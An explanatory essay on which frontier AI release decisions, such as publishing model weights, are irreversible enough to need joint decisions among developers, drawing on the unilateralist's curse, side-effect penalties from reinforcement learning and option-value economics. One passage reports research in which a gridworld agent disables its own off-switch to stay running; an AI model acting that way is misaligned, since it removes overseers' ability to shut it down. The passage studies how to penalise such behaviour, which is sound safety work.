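# Which Frontier AI Actions Are Irreversible Enough to Require Joint Decisions

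## Forms of release, and how one developer can decide for everyone

A frontier AI developer is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability at the time. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and, in China, DeepSeek. Such a developer constantly decides who may use its models and in what form, and it can reverse most of these decisions. If a chatbot update turns out badly, the company can restore the old version on its own servers. A few decisions cannot be reversed. Once a company has posted the file that contains a model on the internet and strangers have copied it, nobody can retrieve every copy. The consequences then fall on people who had no part in the choice, including other developers. The problem for AI governance is whether some steps are so serious and so hard to reverse that no developer should take them alone, and how to distinguish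 those steps from ordinary software releases.

### Frontier models and their weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can write, program and analyse images instead of doing a single job. This definition is awkward to put into law because the frontier moves whenever somebody trains a better model. California's lawmakers chose a fixed threshold instead. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the state's statute covers general, adaptable models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting those used in later modifications. The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, but harm depends on what the model can do.

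A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. During training, a program runs a huge number of examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The trained weights contain what the model has learned. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet anyone who has the file of weights can copy it for almost nothing.

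Running a model costs more than copying its weights, but far less than training it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, priced the hardware for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had published. It needed at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. The paper distinguishes between a model being available and being accessible. A hobbyist could download this one but not run it, while a well-funded company, criminal group or government could do both.

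Two techniques for altering or imitating a finished model often come up in arguments about release. Fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional data to suit it to a task or change its behavior. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities without anyone copying the teacher's weights.

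### From internal use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels by how much of a system outsiders can access, rather than simply into open and closed. What a developer can take back depends mainly on who holds the weights, and four forms of access cover most cases.

The most closed form of release is internal use, where the developer runs the model only for its own staff and people outside may not know it exists. This is still deployment, since the model can do real work within the company. Michael Parekh's *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (2026) relays Axios reporting that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies' most capable internal models are safe to release, and that staff are debating whether to keep future ones internal.

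Most people use AI through hosted access. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests through an app, a website or an API, which is an interface for other software. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model this way without giving them the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Shevlane with the term "structured access" for the general idea of offering a model's capabilities through a controlled interface, so that the developer can enforce rules, watch for abuse and cut users off.

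Gated weights are a middle option between closed and fully open release. The developer gives the file itself to selected recipients, such as research groups, on conditions. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes this from the ungated download that people usually mean by "open source". Even strict conditions work only as long as every recipient keeps them, and Solaiman points out that the developer cannot fully monitor whether somebody passes the weights on.

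With an open-weight release, anyone may download the model's weights. Meta did this with its Llama models, DeepSeek with R1, and OpenAI with two models in August 2025. Most such releases omit the training data and code, so specialists avoid calling them open source. The benefits are considerable. Researchers can examine the model directly, hospitals and firms can run it without sending private data to anyone, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it to their needs. But as Bengio and colleagues explain, users can remove the safeguards much more easily than with a hosted model, and the developer cannot see who is doing so.

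Developers can move easily along this range only toward greater openness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A company that keeps its weights internal today can still host, gate or publish the model next year, but once it publishes the weights, neither it nor anyone else can return to the more restricted options. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and nobody can recall the models. Yet under the usual release schemes, whether staged, gated or open, each developer alone decides how far to open its own model.

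### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that care and public spirit among developers are not enough to make that arrangement tolerable. They consider a group of actors, any one of whom can take a step that affects all. Every actor wants the common good and goes ahead only if it judges the step beneficial on balance, but honest errors make some estimates of the benefit too high and others too low. The step happens if even one actor judges it favourably, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate in the group, however sensible the average may be.

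One of their examples is the European rabbit in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits there. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly remarking that a few could do little harm. They multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. Once Austin had acted, it made no difference how many other landowners had decided against introducing rabbits.

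The mathematics is short. Let V be the true value of the act, negative if the act is harmful. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and F is the cumulative distribution of that error, so that F(x) is the probability of an error no larger than x. An actor wrongly approves a harmful act when its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which happens with probability p = 1 − F(−V). All N actors hold back with probability F(−V)^N. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore

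P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose that V is −1 and that the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the harm is as large as a typical error in judging it. A single actor correctly holds back about 84% of the time. With five actors, the chance that all hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead and causes the harm is about 58%.

The probability that at least one actor goes ahead rises with the number of actors, and with twelve it is about 87%. Twelve is a realistic number, since Bengio and colleagues count that many companies that published or updated safety frameworks for frontier AI in 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, likewise writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. Greater harm lowers the probability. If V is −2, at least one of five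 actors goes ahead only about 11% of the time, because few errors are large enough to hide so bad a result. If V is −0.5, this happens about 84% of the time, but less is at stake. The expected loss for five actors, which is the harm multiplied by the probability, is greatest when V is near −1, because the harm is substantial and someone is still fairly likely to go ahead.

This calculation leaves out greed and any systematic bias towards action, but real developers also have commercial motives. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure should make the true probability higher than the model's. The model also assumes that developers' errors are independent, which should make its figure too high. Developers read the same research and run many of the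 same tests, so they will often be wrong together. If their errors were identical, the probability would drop back to 16%, the same as for a single developer. Nobody has measured how far AI developers' errors overlap, so the 58% is best read as an illustration of the mechanism.

Another reply is that intelligent actors can correct for the curse. An actor who understands the situation will notice that its own approval decides the matter only when everyone else has declined, and will treat that as evidence against its own estimate. For a case in which harmful and beneficial acts are equally common beforehand, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two actors should each require an estimate above 0.54 before acting, and four should each require about 1. If the five actors in the example all required an estimate of at least 1, the chance of the harmful act would fall from 58% to 11%. A post on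 the forum LessWrong, *rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, concludes that it is a mistake to see the curse as a flaw of collective action that affects every kind of agent. That seems right mathematically, but the remedy requires each actor to know roughly how many others there are and how unreliable their estimates are, and to trust them to apply the same caution. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this.

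Another objection is that much progress began with individuals who defied their peers. The 2016 paper concedes this, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession in its argument. The 2016 paper gives the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. It answers that successful rebels may simply be better remembered than harmful ones, and that earlier societies were so biased towards conformity that some rashness was a useful corrective. Neither answer settles the historical question. But Ellsberg's case does show that irreversibility is not enough to condemn acting alone, since nobody could have made the documents secret again. The justification for requiring a joint decision must also include the size of the possible harm.

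### Joint decisions and what they cost

A joint decision is one that binds several developers and that none of them may take alone. It is stronger than consultation, after which a developer can still do as it likes, or parallel restraint, which any developer can abandon. A large group of American microbiologists set a precedent in mid-1974 when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

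Deciding together can remove most of the curse. If the five actors in the worked example put the harmful act to a majority vote, at least three of them must make the same mistake at once, and the chance of going ahead falls from 58% to about 3%. (A veto for every member would bring the opposite trouble, with the most pessimistic judge blocking good acts.)

Joint decisions have serious drawbacks, starting with delay. The microbiologists needed more than half a year to deal with one family of techniques. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) listed five new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a single issue of his newsletter, *AI #195*, on 19 November. A committee working at Asilomar's speed would fall behind within a month, and users would have to wait for harmless fixes and improvements.

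Reaching agreement is also difficult. Bostrom and colleagues observe that sharing information is burdensome, that describing a dangerous discovery may itself spread it, and that people can remain divided after hearing all the evidence. Rival companies would also have to discuss unreleased products with one another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, separates the measures that Anthropic can adopt by itself from those that need the whole industry, and warns that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a company halting AI capabilities research alone can define the halt to fit its existing teams and projects, which is much easier than finding a definition that suits everyone.

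Developers therefore cannot decide everything jointly, and a rule requiring them to would probably fail because there would be too many cases to handle. Joint decisions are slow, so they seem poorly suited to releasing a new version of a hosted chatbot and much better suited to publishing the weights of the most capable model in existence. Transferring weights to a few chosen partners, publishing a new training technique and launching an autonomous agent with access to other people's computers fall between these two cases. Which of these acts justify a joint decision?

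## What makes an action irreversible

A rule about irreversible acts needs to define "irreversible", which people who use the word seldom do. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues examined 91 scientific articles that made substantial use of the terms "reversible" or "irreversible" and found that 74.7% never defined either (*The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, 2024). Scientists in one field can often rely on a shared understanding of the terms, but rival AI companies could not, because a company that wanted to publish a model would choose whichever meaning let it do so.

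For joint decisions, it is most useful to define an action as irreversible if nobody can later restore the earlier set of choices, in the time that matters, without unacceptable expense or harm. This settles three things that ordinary speech leaves unclear: what has to be restored, whether expense and harm count, and whether it matters how long restoration takes.

### Acts, harms and costs

People call an act irreversible when nobody can withdraw it, as with a secret told to a stranger. They also use the word for a harm that nobody can repair, such as a death, and for a change that people could undo only at enormous expense or too late to help, such as the erosion of a valley's soil. These conditions often occur separately. For example, a drug company can withdraw a contaminated medicine from every pharmacy after some patients have died of it, but nobody can repair those deaths.

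Ronald Howard, the engineer who named the field of decision analysis in the 1960s, defined a decision as an irrevocable allocation of resources. By this definition, a manager who resolves to build a factory has not made a decision until money or labour has gone into it, so any consultation has to happen before then. But the definition is far too broad to serve as a test for joint decisions, since it also covers buying lunch. The economists' idea of a sunk cost, meaning money that the spender cannot recover, is nearly as broad. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that even office equipment is partly a sunk cost, because it usually resells for much less than its purchase price.

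Lawyers start from the harm. American courts normally grant a preliminary injunction, an order halting an activity before trial, only if the plaintiff shows that "irreparable harm" is likely without it. Some appeal courts used to presume such harm in environmental cases. Sunstein (2018) recounts in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that the Supreme Court rejected this presumption in 1987, but added that money can seldom remedy an environmental injury. He counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state or if the available remedy is not enough. Whether a remedy is enough is a value judgement that measurement cannot settle.

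The 2008 essay also separates an economic reason for caring about irreversible loss from an ethical one. The economic reason is that such a loss reduces flexibility, which is valuable to people who are uncertain about the future. The ethical reason is that some losses destroy something irreplaceable, such as a species of tiger. Sunstein concludes only that money is a different sort of good, not that tigers are infinitely valuable. The economic reason probably carries more weight for AI releases, since developers rarely know at launch everything that other people will be able to do with a model, though any resulting deaths would also be irreplaceable losses.

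Neither reason makes permanence alarming by itself. A lost wisdom tooth, in Sunstein's example, is gone for good and justifies no special precautions.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each only describes a change or also partly evaluates it. The thermodynamic sense is of little use for policy. As Buhr and colleagues note, large-scale processes are naturally irreversible in physics, so this sense cannot distinguish one business decision from another. A definition that sorts acts into serious and trivial has to include some evaluation, and here the word "bearable" supplies it. A cost that Google could bear might ruin a small company, and those who would have to pay for the repair may not be those who acted.

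Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. He defines it as the ability to maintain and restore the functional performance of a system, and describes a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility as its end. Where a change falls on this scale depends on how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke, and whether something else can replace what was lost. Whether a replacement is possible depends on whether people value the thing for its function or for its identity. For example, a factory that loses a pump recovers fully by installing another, but a library that loses the only manuscript of a poem cannot recover by buying a different poem.

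The cost of undoing a decision, which *Reversal Costs* (Mielniczuk and Pi, 2016) calls its reversal cost, usually changes with time. A few people with guns might have undone Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in Australia in the first weeks, but a generation later no amount of shooting would have. Because an act can be reversible at first and irreversible within weeks, a definition of irreversibility has to specify the period it covers.

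The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has changed its definition of irreversibility, and Buhr and colleagues reproduce both versions. The IPCC's fifth assessment called a change irreversible if natural recovery took substantially longer than the change itself. The sixth calls it irreversible if recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". The older definition would give absurd results for human acts. Spilling a glass of milk takes a second and mopping it up takes five minutes, so the spill would count as irreversible. So would almost every software release, because pressing the release button also takes a second. The newer definition avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose the time scale. For a glacier, it may be centuries. For a software flaw that burglars can exploit within hours, it is short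 enough that a remedy taking a week would come too late.

### Lost states and ways back

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain rewards, define the idea more exactly. They describe the world as a set of states that the program, called an agent, moves between by acting. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on risk prevention for AI agents, gives the classical definition from automated planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the state that came before it. An action is irreversible if no such sequence exists.

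Many learning methods assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call such an environment ergodic and say that any mistake in it can eventually be forgiven. Real machines do not work in such environments, since a robot helicopter that crashes cannot repair itself. Requiring a guaranteed return would rule out flying altogether, because an accident is always possible. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the agent follow a plan only if, whenever its operators recall it, it can return to its home state with a probability of at least δ, a safety level that the operators choose.

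A remedy that certainly exists does not make an action reversible if nobody can identify it. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's counter-examples, an agent is about to leave home for a place from which there is certainly a way back, but it does not know which of two equally likely routes is the right one. Moldovan and Abbeel class the trip as unsafe because the agent has no single plan that reliably brings it home.

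Predicting that an action can be reversed is also a poor substitute for having a way to reverse it. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combined an estimate of each action's reversibility with a mechanism that rolled back bad actions. In two benchmark environments, the combination cut catastrophic failures and illegal actions by more than 99%. Tests that removed each component in turn showed that rollback was critical and that one form of reversibility estimate did harm without it.

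### Measuring how much an act forecloses

A test that asks only whether the old state is lost has a serious weakness: it treats small and large losses alike. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out to correct this. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps from x to y, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over all the plans that the agent could follow. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and lower values make slow routes count for less. With γ equal to 1, R is simply the best available chance of ever arriving. The obvious penalty for an act is 1 − R, with R measured back to the old state. But this reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the way back has gone, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred.

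Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the old one. It compares the agent's present state x with a baseline state b, and averages the losses over the whole set S of states:

d(x; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0).

A robot is in a room with three vases, which it can break but not mend. If we track only whether each vase is whole or broken, the room has eight possible states, and all eight are reachable while every vase is whole. If the robot breaks one vase, four states remain reachable, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. If it breaks all three, only one state remains reachable, and the penalty is 7/8, or 0.875. The simple measure gives 1 in both cases.

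The difference changed how agents behaved when Krakovna and colleagues tested them in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocked the agent's path to its goal, and any push made the exact starting position unreachable. An agent with the simple penalty therefore took the short route and pushed the box into a corner, where it stuck permanently. An agent with the relative penalty took a longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

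One limit of the measure is that the score barely rises after the first few vases break. With ten vases, breaking one scores 0.5 and breaking all ten scores 0.999. The formula also gives every state equal weight, although people care far more about some than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights, which would have to come from human judgement.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost abilities instead of lost states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a list of auxiliary goals besides its real task and penalises any act that changes how well it could pursue them:

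Penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

Here Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose the robot has three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if a different vase survives. The penalty is then 1 for breaking one vase and 3 for breaking all three, so it grows with the damage. Turner and colleagues generated the goals at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in their tests, so nobody needs to guess the right goals in advance. This seems to work because a badly damaged world is worse for most purposes, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

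The penalty covers gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue goals. An agent that disables its own off-switch can pursue nearly every goal better than one that is about to be shut down, so a measure that counts only losses would not penalize it. In five gridworlds, the full version of the method avoided the bad outcome every time. Relative reachability in its original form failed twice, once by disabling the switch, though Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass with their other design choices. The drawback of penalizing gains is that mending a broken vase incurs as large a penalty as breaking it.

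Delay caused a different failure in a simpler version of the method, which compared acting with waiting only one step ahead. In the paper's example, an agent gains 1 for every step that it stays switched on, and has two steps in which to disable the switch. With the default discount factor of 0.996, its future is worth 250 if it acts now and 249 if it waits, because it could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference, 1, although 250 is at stake. Any assessment that considers only an act's immediate consequences can go wrong in the same way.

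Both measures share a flaw that matters more for governance. They compare an act with doing nothing, so doing nothing incurs no penalty, however much is lost through it. Both teams chose this baseline to prevent meddling. Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent that compared the world with its starting state would snatch sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it, since eating is irreversible. But they also give the case of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means letting go of the wheel and crashing. Compared with that crash, spilling coffee on the seats incurs no penalty.

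### Four questions to ask of any act

Nobody can list the states of the real world, so a company or regulator needs questions that people can answer beforehand.

**Can the actor stop it?** The actor must be able to end the activity without anyone else's permission or help. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) includes a similar requirement in its scheme for rating the commands that AI agents give to other software. Formal power to stop may not be enough. In a case that Sunstein discusses, Stephen Breyer, then an appeal judge, argued that officials are much less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than to abandon one they have just begun.

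**Does stopping reach every copy?** Deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it. Waghmare and Sufi count an earlier state as exactly restored only if no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. They put deliberate disclosure in their most severe class even when the sender can delete the message.

**Can the effects be repaired?** Stopping an action does not undo the effects it has already had. Repairing them may mean restoring the old state or compensating for its loss, and either can cause new damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, deleting a table that an agent had created restored the original state exactly but also destroyed a row that someone else had added in the meantime.

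**Does all this happen before serious harm?** The relevant time is the total needed to notice the problem, decide what to do, stop the activity, reach the copies and make repairs. If serious harm occurs sooner, the actor fails even with good answers to the other questions.

Honest people will answer these questions differently. Waghmare and Sufi compared their draft ratings of 148 software tools with ratings that one of them later approved with an AI system's help. The two sets agreed on 75 tools, and where they differed, the later rating was nearly always more severe. Part of the disagreement came from unstated assumptions about who might have seen a change and who would carry out the recovery. If experts can differ over deleting a file, a group of companies will differ over releasing a model, and they should have to write down such assumptions with their answers.

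### A deleted model and a leaked password

Suppose that a developer erases the only known copy of a model's weights and the data on the disk is overwritten. It is then too late to stop the erasure. The question about copies now works in reverse, since a single forgotten backup would solve the problem. Without one, the developer would have to pay for the whole training run again and wait months for it to finish. Even then, the new weights would not match the old ones unless the developer reproduced every detail of the original run. By Verbruggen's distinction, the developer can replace the model's function but has probably lost its identity for good. That loss may not matter to customers, who want a model that works, but it would matter a great deal to investigators trying to learn why that particular model had misbehaved.

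Deleting a model and restricting access to it both keep it from the public, but only deletion is irreversible. The loss falls largely on the developer, who can usually avoid it by keeping one secure copy, so irreversibility alone is not a reason to involve anyone else.

The owner of a leaked password cannot make a stranger forget it or find every written copy, but can make all the copies useless by changing the password. If the owner does this before anybody logs in, the leak does no harm. The danger is reversible even though the disclosure is not, because the password only opens a lock that the owner still controls. The question about copies should therefore be whether the actor can either retrieve them or make them harmless. A leaked recipe for a poison cannot be made harmless in this way, because it works without any lock that its author could change. The fourth question still applies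 to the password, because a thief who logs in within a minute and copies the files inside creates a new disclosure that changing the password will not undo.

### Time, delay and doing nothing

Sunstein argues that whether an act is irreversible depends on how it is described. He is answering an old objection that the concept is empty because time runs one way, which makes every act irreversible. He accepts that a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July elsewhere. Any act described as "doing exactly this at exactly this moment" is irreversible by definition. But environmentalists who speak of irreversible change mean something much narrower, a large and lasting change in the conditions that people live under.

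The definition in terms of choices makes the same reply more precise. The couple has lost one July but can choose among the same destinations next year, so their set of choices is nearly what it was. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how AI agents can change course in the middle of a task, handles the matter in a similar way. It leaves elapsed time out of the agent's state altogether, as a sunk cost with no bearing on what to roll back. (An opposite objection, that nothing is irreversible if one waits long enough, fails for a related reason. A glacier that returns in ten thousand years is of no use to the farmers who now depend on its water.)

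Leaving time out works for a holiday or a software task, but some choices are available only for a limited time. Suppose a regulator holds back an effective drug for a year to gather more data, and several hundred patients die who would have lived. By the four questions, the policy of delay is easy to withdraw, because the regulator can approve the drug at any time and its approval will reach every pharmacy. But the harm is irreversible, because patients die while the regulator waits.

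Sunstein finds the same pattern in the courts. An injunction against a logging road may protect a forest, but if loggers need the road to remove diseased trees, the injunction may let the infection spread. Either choice may then cause irreversible losses, and the only sensible course is to compare their size and likelihood. AI developers who jointly postpone a release face the same comparison if the model would have helped doctors or exposed flaws in hospital software.

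The harm from delay usually builds up day by day, and whoever imposed the delay can end it when they learn it was a mistake, whereas a secret is out as soon as it is published. This difference often favours waiting, but not always, since a month's delay at the start of an epidemic can decide the outcome. A group that votes to wait should therefore have to answer the four questions about waiting too.

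## The value of keeping a choice open

A developer that delays publishing a model's weights gives up the benefits of publication while it waits, but it can still decide later, when it may know more. In the 1970s, economists studying roads and wilderness worked out how to value this ability. Their method shows when waiting is worth the lost benefits, and why one company's delay may achieve little if its rivals do not wait too.

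### Deciding before or after the news

Suppose a government is considering a road through an old forest, and nobody knows how much people will value the forest in twenty years. Analysts used to estimate the forest's average future value, treat that average as certain, and recommend building if the benefits exceeded the costs. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that this method is biased. Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that replacing uncertain quantities with their averages leads to irreversible choices more often than it should, even for people who do not mind risk. The forest cannot be restored once the road is built, so only a government that waits can use later information about the forest's value to decide whether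 to build.

Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of being able to use information that arrives later. According to the OECD, it arises only when uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn occur together. If a government could restore a forest it had built on, it could still respond to bad news after building. If it would learn nothing new, waiting would only postpone the same decision.

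Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the standard model, which has two periods. B₁(1) and B₁(0) are the first-period benefits of acting and of waiting. B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ) are the second-period benefits with and without the act, where θ is the fact that nobody yet knows. Acting now settles both periods, so it is worth

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)],

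where E means the average over the possible values of θ. A decision-maker who waits, and who will learn θ before choosing again, can pick the better option in every case:

V(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

One who waits but learns nothing has to pick whichever option is better on average:

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

Quasi-option value is the difference V(0) − V*(0). It can never be negative, because an informed decision-maker can always ignore the news and do what an uninformed one would do. It is zero if no possible news would change the decision. Fisher credits Hanemann with interpreting it as a value of information conditional on having waited. Hanemann also found, in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), that some of the conclusions need modifying when the choice is a matter of degree instead of all or nothing.

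### An example with model weights

Suppose a developer has finished a model and is choosing between hosted access and open release over two periods of equal length. Hosted access brings society a benefit of 6 per period. Open release brings 10 per period if the model turns out to be safe and −5 if it doesn't, because people will misuse it and nobody can recall it. The developer estimates a 0.8 probability that the model is safe, so open release brings 7 per period on average. These figures are illustrative.

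| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Host in both periods | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Host, then decide without news | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Host, learn the truth, then decide | 6 | 9.2 | 15.2 |

The 9.2 is a probability-weighted average of two cases. If the developer learns that the model is safe, it publishes the weights and society gets 10. If it learns that the model is unsafe, it keeps hosting and society gets 6. The average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2.

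The developer should hold the weights back. Publishing at once leads by 14 to 13 if the developer ignores the chance to learn, but the quasi-option value is 15.2 − 13, or 2.2, which is more than that lead of 1. All of the 2.2 comes from the unsafe case, which has a probability of 0.2 and in which hosting is worth 11 more than open release.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, treat this quantity as a shadow tax, a notional charge that corrects the decision of someone who has ignored learning. A charge of 2.2 reduces the value of immediate release from 14 to 11.8, which is below 13. They also warn against adding it as a benefit to a calculation that already allows for learning. A developer that added 2.2 to 15.2 would count the value of learning twice.

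An irreversible action can still be worth taking immediately. If the developer compared only average outcomes, it would publish whenever it thought the model at least 73% likely to be safe. Once it accounts for what it could learn by waiting, the threshold rises to about 85%. A developer that was 90% sure should therefore publish immediately, even though it could never take the weights back. Arrow and Fisher likewise treated irreversibility as lowering the net benefit of an act, not as grounds for forbidding it.

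The result also depends on how much the developer learns while holding the model. If its tests have a 50% chance of revealing the truth and otherwise reveal nothing, holding is worth 14.1, barely more than release. If that chance is below about 45%, immediate release is better. A pause during which nobody studies the model is therefore hard to justify on these grounds.

Quasi-option value is a poor measure of danger. If an unsafe release cost 50 per period instead of 5, open release would be worth −2 on average, and even a developer that ignored the chance to learn more would keep the model hosted. Quasi-option value would rise only from 2.2 to 3.2, and it would then be the value of still being able to publish if the model proved safe. For the most dangerous models, expected loss alone rules out release. Quasi-option value changes the decision when publication looks slightly better on average,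 which is probably when developers are most likely to disagree.

### Option value as insurance and as an investment measure

Environmental economists also use "option value" for a kind of insurance premium. Someone unsure whether she will ever visit a national park may pay more than her expected enjoyment is worth to guarantee that it stays open. Fisher explains that this premium depends on risk aversion and can be positive or negative. Quasi-option value exists even without risk aversion, and every figure in the table is a plain average. Cautious and bold developers could therefore agree to wait if they agreed about the probabilities and the stakes.

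Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized another measure, from finance, in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. It is the best result available to someone who can wait minus the best result available to someone who must act now or never. In the example, this is 15.2 − 14, or 1.2. Fisher argued that this measure was equivalent to quasi-option value, but Mensink and Requate (2005) found a flaw in his proof in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. They split the financial measure into quasi-option value and the value of pure postponement, which is what a decision-maker gains or loses by waiting without learning anything. In the example, quasi-option value is 2.2 and pure postponement is worth 13 − 14, or −1, so the two add up to 1.2.

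*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) describes quasi-option value as the value of learning if one waits, and the Dixit-Pindyck measure as the net value of waiting if one learns. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety tests during a pause it has already agreed to should use the quasi-option value, 2.2, while one deciding whether to pause at all should use the Dixit-Pindyck measure, 1.2.

### When a rival may publish first

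All of this assumes that the weights stay private if the developer keeps them private. But a rival might publish an equivalent model before the second period. If the rival does so without knowing whether such models are safe, the world gets the average result of 7 in the second period whatever the first developer has learned. Holding is then worth only 13. If r is the probability that this happens, the value of holding is

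(1 − r) × 15.2 + r × 13 = 15.2 − 2.2r.

This exceeds 14 only if r is below about 0.55. If r is higher, a developer that cares only about the common good should publish immediately. If a rival is certain to publish, holding loses 1 in the first period and protects nobody in the second.

The number of actors matters here, as it does in the unilateralist's curse. If five rivals each have an independent 15% chance of publishing, then r, the chance that at least one of them publishes, is 56%. Unlike in the unilateralist's curse, the prospect that someone else will act also weakens the careful developer's own reason to wait.

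The outcome then depends on what developers expect of one another. If they expect one another to hold, each does best by holding, and society gets 15.2. If they expect a release, each has a reason to publish first, and society gets 14. An agreement that reduces r to zero is therefore worth 1.2 in this example, and developers who wanted only the common good would have no reason to break it. Real companies also want customers and prestige, so they would need more than an assurance that the others will hold.

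The argument is easy to abuse, because any company that wants to publish can claim that somebody else was about to. The actual value of r depends mainly on the replication lag, the time rivals need to match a withheld model. A developer with a long lead can make a significant difference by waiting alone. When several developers are close together, none can achieve much by waiting alone, so a joint decision is more useful.

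### How far benefits should exceed costs

Business schools traditionally taught that a firm should invest in any project whose expected value, in today's money, is at least its cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, shows why this rule is wrong for irreversible projects. His example is a factory that costs $800 to build, costs nothing to run, and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, which are equally likely. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 after costs, so the project passes the traditional test. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the firm should wait. It should build immediately only if the factory costs less than $642.

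In the more general version, a project's value V changes unpredictably all the time, and the firm can pay an unrecoverable cost I to obtain it whenever it likes. The firm should wait until V reaches the threshold

V* = βI/(β − 1),

where

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}.

In this formula, r is the interest rate, not the probability of a rival's release, δ is the annual return that the firm forgoes by waiting, and σ measures how much the project's value fluctuates in a year. Pindyck sets r and δ at 4% and σ at 20%. These values make β equal to 2, so the firm should invest only when the project is worth at least twice its cost. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, had already reported that under reasonable assumptions it can be optimal to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

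The factor of two depends heavily on those inputs. If uncertainty (σ) rises to 30%, it is better to wait until the project is worth almost 2.8 times its cost. If the cost of delay (δ) doubles to 8% instead, it makes sense to act sooner, at 1.4 times.

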